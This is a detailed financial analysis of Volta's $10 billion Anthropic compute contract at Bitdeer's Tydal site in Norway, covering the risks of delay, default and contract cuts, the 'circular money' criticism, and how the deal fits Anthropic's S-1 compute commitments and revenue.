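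Bitdeer could not comfortably pay for everything itself. At the end of June it had $496 million in cash, including restricted cash, and about $1.8 billion of long-term debt. The remaining work at Tydal would have used practically all of that cash, and Bitdeer's business does not earn enough to replace it quickly. Adjusted earnings, which exclude interest and several other costs, were $69.6 million in the third quarter, according to The Block. At that rate, earning $500 million would take about seven quarters.

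Bitdeer's net loss in the same quarter was $125.5 million, but $54.6 million of that was a non-cash charge on a loan of digital assets, so the loss makes the company look weaker than it is. Still, EconoTimes' *Bitdeer Posts $320.7 Million in Third-Quarter Revenue as Net Loss Widens* (2026) reports gross profit of only $10.8 million, which left little to cover head-office costs and interest.

Bitdeer no longer has a large reserve of Bitcoin to sell either. It held 47 coins at the end of September, down from 2,029 a year earlier. But a related party (a company or person with close ties to Bitdeer) owed it $343.8 million in digital assets, The Block reported. That would pay for about two-thirds of the work that remained in August, if the related party returned the assets promptly and Bitdeer had not promised them to a lender.

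Bitdeer also has to fund projects other than Tydal. As of August, it planned to spend $200 million to $280 million on mining infrastructure during 2026, not counting mining machines. In September, Bitdeer (2026) announced that it had procured more than 100 Nvidia GB300 racks for Malaysia. At $4 million to $5 million each, the racks would cost at least $400 million to $500 million, about as much as finishing Tydal, although customers' prepayments should cover part of that.

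Bitdeer will probably still find the money for Tydal. If a loan is late, the company is more likely to sell more new shares, as it did in the second quarter, than to leave the building unfinished. Selling shares while it is losing money is expensive for existing shareholders, but so is failing to deliver a $4.7 billion lease. In November Potter still described project-level financing as part of the plan to fund AI capacity, and he did not mention a completed loan for Tydal in the remarks The Block quoted.

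### If the halls or the chips are late

Volta has the most to lose from a delay, because it has commitments to both Anthropic and its own suppliers. The amounts below are for one month in the first year, with all the halls open. They assume that Anthropic pays its $10 billion evenly and that all of it is for Tydal. Volta's costs are the same rough estimates used to calculate its margin of 4% to 29%.

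| Monthly amount in the first year | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's payment to Volta | $139 million |
| Rent to Bitdeer | $19 million |
| Electricity | $3 million to $8 million |
| Operations, insurance and bank fees | $8 million to $18 million |
| Loan repayments and interest | $65 million to $89 million |
| Left for Volta | $5 million to $44 million |

If Bitdeer handed over the first half of the capacity a month late, it would collect about $10 million less rent that month. Volta would have to wait for about $69 million from Anthropic. If Volta had already bought the racks, it would also owe its lenders $10 million to $17 million in interest on machines it could not switch on. It would be much better off if it could postpone delivery of the racks.

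Volta might get some of this back from Bitdeer. Leases for new data centres often give the tenant free rent or damages when the landlord is late, and sometimes a right to leave after a long delay. Bitdeer has not disclosed any such terms at Tydal. It is also not known whether Anthropic's six years start when the GPUs are ready or on a fixed date. A delay would only postpone Volta's income if they start when the GPUs are ready, but Volta may lose the income for the period of the delay if they start on a fixed date.

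Anthropic would mainly lose computing time. Half of Tydal would supply about 13 million GPU-hours a month, assuming 36,000 GPUs in total. If Anthropic replaced those hours one for one with B300s at Nebius's list price of $9.50 an hour, it would pay about $55 million a month more than under its contract with Volta. But no provider is likely to have 18,000 spare GPUs at short notice, so Anthropic would more likely have to postpone some work or move it to its other suppliers.

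When a project is late, the customer usually waits rather than cancelling. CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, is a close precedent. In November 2025 it lowered the top of its revenue forecast for that year from $5.35 billion to $5.15 billion because a data-centre developer was behind schedule. The developer was reportedly Core Scientific, another Bitcoin miner that was converting its sites to AI. CoreWeave told investors that the affected customer had accepted a later schedule and that the contract kept its full value. A customer that is short of compute gains little by cancelling, since it would have to wait for capacity from another provider.

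Late deliveries of important electrical components held up 21 megawatts at Bitdeer's mine in Massillon, Ohio, and the company was rebuilding two fire-damaged buildings there that account for another 26 megawatts, according to its second-quarter results. Electrical parts commonly cause trouble at data centres too. Bitdeer told analysts that it had ordered everything with a long delivery time for Tydal, that the parts were due to arrive before the handover dates, and that an engineering analysis supported those dates. It also called the final testing "very critical".

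If the halls are ready but the chips are not, Bitdeer is in a better position. It has promised halls ready for the customer's GPUs, and Volta is responsible for the racks, so rent would presumably be due from the handover. Volta would then owe about $10 million a month for each empty half. Its lenders would probably not have paid out money for racks that had not arrived, so this delay would cost Volta less than having racks but no building.

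Volta can afford a short wait for chips because the $300 million it has raised would pay the full rent for about 15 months if it spent the money on nothing else. The danger is a long delay that lets Anthropic cancel, though it is unknown whether Anthropic has that right. It is also unknown whether Nvidia or Dell would compensate Volta for late deliveries. Large suppliers usually limit what they owe for delays, and a startup has little power to change those terms, even when the supplier is one of its investors.

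### If Volta fails

The effects of a failure would depend heavily on when it happened. Before the racks are running, the project has no income, and Bitdeer may not yet have its letters of credit. The project's backers would have to decide whether to put in more money. If they refused, Bitdeer would look for another tenant and Anthropic for another supplier.

Once the site is running, it would be worth keeping open even if Volta went bankrupt. Anthropic would be paying $139 million a month, and rent, electricity and operations would take only $31 million to $46 million of that, leaving at least $90 million a month for the lenders. If the lenders switched the machines off, they would have to sell 500 used racks, probably at a large loss.

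Lenders to projects like this usually try to prepare for the operator's failure by having a separate company own the equipment and hold the contracts, and by obtaining the right to replace the operator. Volta has at least put the lease in a separate company, Volta Tydal AS. If the parent ran out of money but Volta Tydal did not, Volta Tydal could in principle continue if someone else ran the computers. Bitdeer might be able to do so, since it already rents out GPUs and, as an analyst remarked on the August call, competes with Volta to some extent.

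If Volta Tydal AS went bankrupt too, Norwegian law would generally let the administrators take over its contracts or drop them. They would have a strong reason to keep a profitable contract, but the contracts may let the other parties end them. Anthropic's contract may be with a different Volta company from the one that signed the lease, in which case a rescuer would have to bring the contract and the lease back together.

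The losses would fall roughly as follows:

- Volta's shareholders would probably lose their money first, along with anyone who had invested directly in the Norwegian project.
- The lenders would get back whatever the contract with Anthropic or the sale of the racks brought in.
- Bitdeer would claim on its letters of credit, if it has them, and would keep the building.
- Anthropic would lose its supply if nobody kept the site running. It would also lose any advance payments that Volta had already spent, unless it had obtained security for them.

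Anthropic's risk is hard to judge because nobody has disclosed whether it is paying in advance. If it pays monthly for computing it has already received, Volta's failure would mainly interrupt its supply. If it has prepaid a large sum, Anthropic would be one of Volta's biggest creditors. Customers who prepay that much often ask for a claim on the equipment, but lenders normally want the first claim.

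### If Anthropic cuts back

Volta has only one announced customer, so it could not cover a missed payment with other income. In the high-cost estimate, Volta has $5 million left each month, so it would fall short if Anthropic cut its payments by more than about 3%. In the low-cost estimate, the limit is 31%. If Anthropic paid for only half of the capacity, Volta could not make its loan payments under either estimate.

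Lenders would therefore want a take-or-pay term, which would require Anthropic to pay for the computing power whether or not it used it. Neither company has confirmed that the contract includes one. Even a strict term protects Volta only as long as Anthropic can pay. If Anthropic were in financial difficulty, it could still ask for a lower price, and a supplier with only one customer might have to agree.

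Anthropic would most want to cut back when compute was plentiful and cheap, which is also when Volta would find it hardest to replace the income. At late-2026 prices, a cutback would do Volta little harm. Older chips were renting for $9.50 an hour, so Volta could probably rent the released GPUs to someone else for more than the $5.28 it gets now. But Anthropic would have no reason to release them at those prices, because it could use them or, if its contract allows, sublet them at a profit.

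Nscale depends on Anthropic for much more, about $44.6 billion according to its September prospectus, though it at least has Microsoft as another large customer. If Anthropic's growth stopped, Volta and Nscale would be looking for new customers at the same time as other companies that had built for Anthropic, so Volta might have to rent out its GPUs in a weak market.

This would affect Bitdeer only if Volta stopped paying rent. The rent is initially 14% of what Anthropic pays Volta, so Volta could lose most of its revenue and still cover the rent, if its lenders let it pay Bitdeer first. They probably would for a while, since the racks are worth little to them without a building and power.

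### The four years after Anthropic's contract

Even if everybody keeps to the agreements, Volta must pay about $1.2 billion of rent between the end of Anthropic's contract in early 2033 and the date around the end of 2036 when the break right allows the lease to end early.

The gap is less risky for Volta than that sum suggests. If Volta repays its equipment loan over Anthropic's six years, its largest monthly cost would be gone by then. Rent in the seventh year would be about $277 million, a sixth of what Anthropic pays in a year. With electricity and operations added at the earlier rates, Volta would need roughly $1.30 to $1.90 per GPU-hour to break even with all the GPUs in use, which is between a quarter and a little over a third of the present price.

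Six-year-old Rubins may not earn that much, since the oldest chips now rent for less. Anthropic might renew at a lower price. Volta could also borrow billions of dollars again to replace the racks, or rent the halls to another company that brings its own. Renting out the halls might be easiest if connected sites in Norway are still scarce, but Volta may need Bitdeer's consent to sublet.

Volta could save for these years out of its earlier profits. The contract should leave it with between $0.4 billion and $2.9 billion over six years, which would cover the rent in the better cases if the money stays in the project. But its owners would rather take the profits as they are earned. Lenders often make a borrower keep cash in reserve, but those who expect to be repaid by 2033 have little reason to insist on a reserve for 2036.

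The letters of credit should therefore matter most to Bitdeer just after Anthropic's contract ends. If the site became unprofitable, Volta might abandon the lease by letting its subsidiary fail, unless the parent has guaranteed the rent. Letters still worth $1.3 billion in 2033 would cover all the rent until the break right. If they had expired or shrunk to a few months' rent by then, Bitdeer would have a large claim against a subsidiary with old computers and no customer.

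Volta could also gain from the gap. If data centre space becomes more expensive by 2033, Volta will have four more years in the halls at a price fixed in 2026, and could charge the next customer more.

### The criticism that the money is circular

Nvidia owns part of Volta, which will spend most of its equipment budget on Nvidia's chips. Critics of the AI boom call such arrangements circular because a supplier invests in a customer, the customer spends the money on the supplier's products, and the supplier reports the sale as revenue. This can make demand look stronger than it is. The usual comparison is with Lucent and Nortel, telecoms equipment makers that lent money to their customers around 2000 and lost heavily when many of those customers failed.

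Taken literally, the charge that Nvidia funds its own sales applies to very little of the spending at Tydal. Volta raised $300 million in total from its investors, while the racks and related equipment should cost $4.1 billion to $5.0 billion. Even if Nvidia had supplied the whole $300 million and Volta had spent it all on chips, that would have paid for only 6% to 7% of the equipment. Most of the money has to come from lenders and infrastructure investors, who gain nothing from making Nvidia's sales look good.

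In November 2025 Nvidia also agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which is now reportedly paying Volta $10 billion to use Nvidia's chips, so some of Nvidia's money could return to Nvidia through Volta. The equal sums are a coincidence, and Anthropic has much more money from other investors and from customers who pay for Claude. Nvidia's investment probably lets Anthropic buy somewhat more compute than it otherwise would, but Anthropic would very likely want the compute even without the investment.

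Nvidia has also taken on less of the risk at Tydal than in some other deals. At the Texas site that Lambda will use to serve Anthropic, Nvidia itself reportedly leases the data centre. If Lambda failed, Nvidia would still owe the rent on a building meant for its own chips. At Tydal, banks are supposed to back the rent owed to Bitdeer.

Nvidia's position also differs from Lucent's because Lucent lent its customers the money to buy its equipment and lost those loans when they failed. Nvidia or Dell will presumably be paid for the racks around the time of delivery, mostly with money lent by others. If Volta failed two years later, Nvidia would lose its shares in the company but keep the money from the sale. The lenders would be less protected, and they may have taken Nvidia's investment as a sign that Volta was safe.

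The stronger version of the criticism is that so many of these companies depend on demand for AI. If that demand fell sharply, Anthropic would need less compute, used racks would lose value, Volta would struggle to find another customer, and Nvidia's investments would fall together with its sales. The lenders' two main protections, Anthropic's payments and the racks, would weaken at the same time. Bitdeer's letters of credit would still be good as long as the banks that issued them could pay, which is probably why Bitdeer made them a condition of keeping the lease.

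## How the contract fits Anthropic's other computing commitments

Anthropic declined to comment on the Volta contract in August, but in the autumn it disclosed a good deal about the rest of its computing in its S-1, the registration statement a company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the American public. It made the S-1 public on 26 October and amended it on 2 and 10 November. Like Bitdeer's disclosures, the filing carries legal liability, so it is better evidence on Anthropic's contracts than any press report. It is still a draft, and the cover of the 10 November version, *S-1/A-2*, carries the usual warning that the information is incomplete and may change.

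### What Anthropic has promised to pay

By 10 November Anthropic had $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, almost all for computing and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion of this in the year to September 2027. It expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). These figures imply average payments of about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030, and about $30 billion a year over the next 15 years.

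Anthropic will pay more than this total because it will sign more contracts. The total also excludes $150 billion to $175 billion of possible payments under arrangements without a fixed sum, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*.

Very little of the spending in Anthropic's computing commitments is for equipment it buys outright. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, while by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

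Several smaller totals still circulate. In September, Reuters reported a total of at least $518 billion for only six partners, based on a confidential draft of the filing. CNA ran the story as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. After the October filing, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* put the named deals at $782 billion to $807 billion by adding up minimums, ceilings and estimates. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* rightly warns against comparing totals based on different definitions.

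Some of the growth is real, however. Between the draft that Reuters saw and the October filing, Anthropic's minimum with Microsoft rose from $31.4 billion to $44.9 billion, and its ceiling with SpaceX rose from $84.5 billion to $120.5 billion. Those two increases alone total $49.5 billion, about five times the value of the Volta contract.

The Volta deal is therefore small by Anthropic's standards. It is about 2% of the total in The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* and 1.1% of the $900.9 billion. If the halls open on time, the GPUs start running immediately and Anthropic spreads its payments evenly, it will owe Volta roughly $1.0 billion by the end of September 2027, or 1.5% of its computing bills due by then.

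### Whether Volta appears in the filing

Volta is not among the suppliers that reporters have found in the filing. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* lists large contracts with Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, SpaceX, Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), Nscale, Lambda and Broadcom. The table of contracts that Tom's Hardware compiled has no entry for Volta either.

Volta's absence is only very weak evidence against Bloomberg's report that Anthropic is the customer. Companies usually describe only the contracts that are large enough to matter to investors, and the smallest in the Tom's Hardware table, with AMD, should exceed $20 billion, twice the size of Volta's. Akamai also has a computing agreement with Anthropic and is missing too. Anthropic mentions further deals in the filing without describing them.

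The named contracts with stated sums come to about $637 billion, which leaves roughly $264 billion of the total for everything else, including data-centre leases and power. That remainder could easily include Volta's $10 billion contract, but outsiders could not identify it by subtraction.

In a risk factor added on 2 November, Anthropic warns that some of its suppliers depend on outside financing or credit support, and that without it their capacity may be "delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered" (quoted in *Anthropic, Amended*, from the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). This describes Volta's position well, but it also describes Nscale and Lambda.

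The risk may have grown since Volta signed. In late October Elon Musk wrote that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centres, a description that fits Volta. Musk is not a neutral source, because his company SpaceX competes with such companies to sell computing power.

Anthropic also disclosed that $213.8 billion of its commitments either carry termination rights or still depend on conditions such as a supplier's financing. Volta's contract might be among them, but there is no way to tell. Only $4.3 billion of that total falls due by September 2027, so Volta's $1.0 billion would be nearly a quarter of that amount.

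### The main contracts side by side

In the table below, "announced" means that Anthropic has disclosed the contract in its filing or in a public statement. The sums and dates of the announced contracts come mostly from Tom's Hardware. Anthropic gives no power figures in the filing, so it can't be used to calculate a total in gigawatts. The power figures for Amazon and Broadcom are from InterCapital, an investment site and a fairly weak source. Microsoft's is from tportal's *Novi moćan AI savez*, a report on the original announcement, and Google's figure for 2026 is from Associated Press' *Anthropic inks multibillion-dollar deal with Google for AI chips* (2025). Amazon designs Trainium chips, and Google designs TPUs.

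| Supplier | Agreed | Sum | Term | Power | Chips | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | April 2026 | At least $110 billion | To April 2036 | Up to 5 GW | Trainium and others | Announced |
| Google | October 2025, April 2026 | At least $114.5 billion | To July 2033 | Over 1 GW in 2026, more later | TPUs | Announced |
| Broadcom | April 2026 | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases | About 3.5 GW, with Google | TPUs | Announced |
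| Microsoft | November 2025 | At least $44.9 billion | To May 2033 | Up to 1 GW | Nvidia, including Vera Rubin | Announced |
| SpaceX | May to October 2026 | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Not stated | Nvidia | Announced |
| Fluidstack | November 2025 | $50 billion | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Announced |
| Nscale | August 2026 | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | 460 MW | Vera Rubin | Announced |
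| Lambda | By October 2026 | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | About 350 MW for most of it | Nvidia | Announced |
| Volta | By August 2026 | $10 billion | Six years | 133 MW gross | Vera Rubin | Reported |

The Fluidstack entry is not really comparable with the others. Anthropic announced it as a plan to build data centres in Texas and New York, so the $50 billion is planned investment rather than the price of a computing service.

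The contracts also differ in how firmly they bind Anthropic. In the draft that Reuters saw, about 80% of the spending was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. Under the Amazon contract, for example, Anthropic must pay the difference if it spends less than the agreed minimum, and it can leave only if Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to fix it, according to Mint's *Explained*.

The SpaceX agreements have much looser terms, since either side can end them on 90 days' notice once their initial periods run out in January and March 2027.

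Anthropic's contracts with Nscale and Lambda are the best guide to what Volta probably agreed to, because both companies are also neoclouds that have to raise money and build before they can deliver. Nscale bills Anthropic only for capacity it has delivered and Anthropic has accepted. Anthropic can end the contract if Nscale misses its delivery or availability targets, and it has a similar right if Lambda misses delivery milestones.

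Volta has a shorter record than either company, so it probably did not get easier terms. If its contract follows the same pattern, Anthropic owes nothing for Tydal until the GPUs work and can cancel after a long delay, but must pay for the full six years if Volta meets its obligations. This is an inference from two similar contracts, and Volta's could differ.

### Why Anthropic would add a small, new supplier

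Anthropic has given no reasons for choosing Volta. It has often explained why it wants more computing power in general, mainly citing demand. When it extended its agreement with Google and Broadcom in April, Anthropic (2026) wrote of "extraordinary demand" from customers. A month later, announcing its $65 billion funding round, Anthropic (2026) named more compute as one use for the money. The Information reports that demand for two Anthropic products, Claude Code and Cowork, surprised the company.

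In its S-1, Anthropic wrote that it had consistently been short of compute and that customers wanted more than it could supply. Its spending supports this claim, though a company promising investors growth has some reason to make it. In the third quarter, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of computing power on short-term commitments, which it said cost significantly more than comparable long-term capacity. SpaceX probably supplied most of it, since SpaceX received about the same amount of revenue that quarter from its largest customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic.

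Anthropic plans to replace this expensive short-term compute as its long-term capacity arrives, so early delivery is valuable to it. The handover at Tydal should be complete by March 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic locks in $10 billion of compute from Volta*. AMD's first capacity is also due in 2027, and Nscale's West Virginia campus is due only late that year. Few sites still available in the summer of 2026 can have offered Vera Rubin chips so soon, which is probably the best single explanation for the deal.

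Tydal, however, will replace only a small part of what SpaceX supplies. At full delivery, SpaceX will charge about $3.1 billion a month, compared with $139 million for Volta.

Another stated reason for using many suppliers is to avoid depending on just one. Anthropic has written software that spreads its work across Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips, and says this lowers both costs and dependence, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*, a summary of reporting by Fortune. Volta doesn't add to the range of chips, since Anthropic already gets Nvidia GPUs from Microsoft, SpaceX, Nscale and Lambda.

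The contract gives Anthropic a supplier that has no AI models of its own to sell. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each invest in Anthropic, supply it with computing power, distribute its models and compete with it. Anthropic warned in the draft filing that their incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own. In the first half of 2026, 48% of Anthropic's revenue came through the three companies' cloud services. If one of them decided to favour its own models, Anthropic could lose computing power and sales at the same time.

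Anthropic's main answer to that problem is a different arrangement called Anthropic Direct. Other companies provide the site and electricity and run the building, while Anthropic leases the chips itself. The headline of *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes this as Anthropic setting up its own data centres. One advantage is that Anthropic can secure the building early and choose the chips later. It cannot do that at Tydal, because Volta owns the machines and has already chosen Vera Rubin. The Volta deal is therefore not part of the Direct strategy, which again suggests that Anthropic made the deal to get computing power quickly.

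The remaining explanations are guesses by outsiders. Bitdeer's Bryhni expects the customer to serve Europe from Tydal, but Anthropic has not said so. Of the contracts above with a publicly known site, Volta's is the only one in Europe. Norway also applies the EU's data protection rules, which would suit European customers who want their data to stay in the region. But a lab short of compute might have taken the site regardless of its location.

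Bargaining power is a more doubtful motive. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) argues that suppliers currently have the advantage because they can demand long commitments in exchange for access. It quotes Veni Dhir, an investor at ADP Ventures, who thinks suppliers will earn the most certain returns from the AI boom. Anthropic would therefore want more sellers, but 133 megawatts in Norway are unlikely to make Amazon lower its prices. Even with Nscale and Lambda included, the neocloud contracts in the table come to about $96 billion, or 11% of Anthropic's total. Anthropic is more likely to have had leverage over Volta itself.

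### Whether Anthropic's revenue can support the commitments

Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about 13 times as much as a year earlier. It reported a net loss of $104 billion for the same period, including an accounting charge of about $94 billion related to financing agreements, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*. The charge arose because Anthropic's rising valuation made its convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares) more valuable. Because the charge used no cash, the operating result is a much better guide to whether Anthropic can pay its suppliers.

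| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Computing and infrastructure | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Revenue per dollar of computing | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |

Short-term compute and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations both contributed to Anthropic's change from profit to an operating loss in the third quarter. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, blames the compute, but without the charge Anthropic would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion that quarter.

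The optimists' best evidence is that only a small share of Anthropic's computing bill comes from serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware calculated that in the first half of the year Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving them and earned $16.3 billion. Training, research and internal use took at least two-thirds of the compute. Revenue from existing customers easily covers the computing power they use, and Anthropic could sell more of its capacity if its research needs levelled off.

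22V Research (2026) makes a reasonable case for growth, in which Anthropic's computing capacity is expected to double and triple in 2027 and 2028. Newer chips such as Vera Rubin produce far more output per watt, so margins could grow even while prices fall. But 22V takes demand "as a given", and demand is what the pessimists doubt.

Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*. It expected its share offering and a private placement to bring in another $84.6 billion at the middle of the price range. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, written before the third-quarter loss was public, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the company profitable, citing $3.9 billion of positive cash flow in the first half. He thinks it will need even more compute than it has ordered.

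The pessimists' main point is that Anthropic has to keep paying its suppliers while its customers can leave whenever they like, as Kahn (2026) observes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Growth has also slowed, with quarterly revenue rising by $5.4 billion in the third quarter, compared with $6.8 billion in the second. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, and it may lose some of that revenue if it enforces them.

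Anthropic looks able to meet its computing commitments over the next year, but with little room to spare if growth slows. If revenue stayed at the third quarter's level, Anthropic would take in about $68 billion in a year, slightly less than the $70.7 billion it owes. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that revenue over the four quarters after September would reach $193.6 billion if it kept growing at the third quarter's percentage rate, and $81.7 billion if growth slowed sharply. The higher figure would easily cover the commitments, but the lower one would leave only $11 billion for everything else. Partner fees and marketing alone would take about $15 billion at the rate of the first half, so Anthropic would have to draw on its reserves, which are large enough for a year like that.

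Payments average $117 billion a year from late 2027 to 2030. For computing to take the same share of revenue as in the third quarter, revenue would have to reach about $200 billion a year, three times the present rate. Anthropic would get there in the first half of 2028 if it kept adding $5.4 billion to its quarterly revenue each quarter, so its percentage growth could fall a long way without causing trouble. Flat or falling revenue would be a serious problem, because the minimums owed to Google, Amazon and Microsoft would not fall with it.

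Anthropic can cover lease payments by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion of convertible notes, normally at 9% interest. The rate rises to 13% if Anthropic fails to meet certain revenue conditions, so borrowing becomes more expensive when Anthropic is most likely to need it.

The Volta contract is small next to Anthropic's other computing commitments. Its annual cost of $1.67 billion equals about nine days of Anthropic's revenue at the third quarter's rate. If sales disappointed, Anthropic would probably end the SpaceX agreements first, as Cape Fear Advisors also assumes, because they cost the most each month and need only 90 days' notice. Ending them would save about 22 times as much as ending the Volta contract. Volta is therefore fairly well protected against a moderate slowdown at Anthropic, its only announced customer, but not against a collapse.
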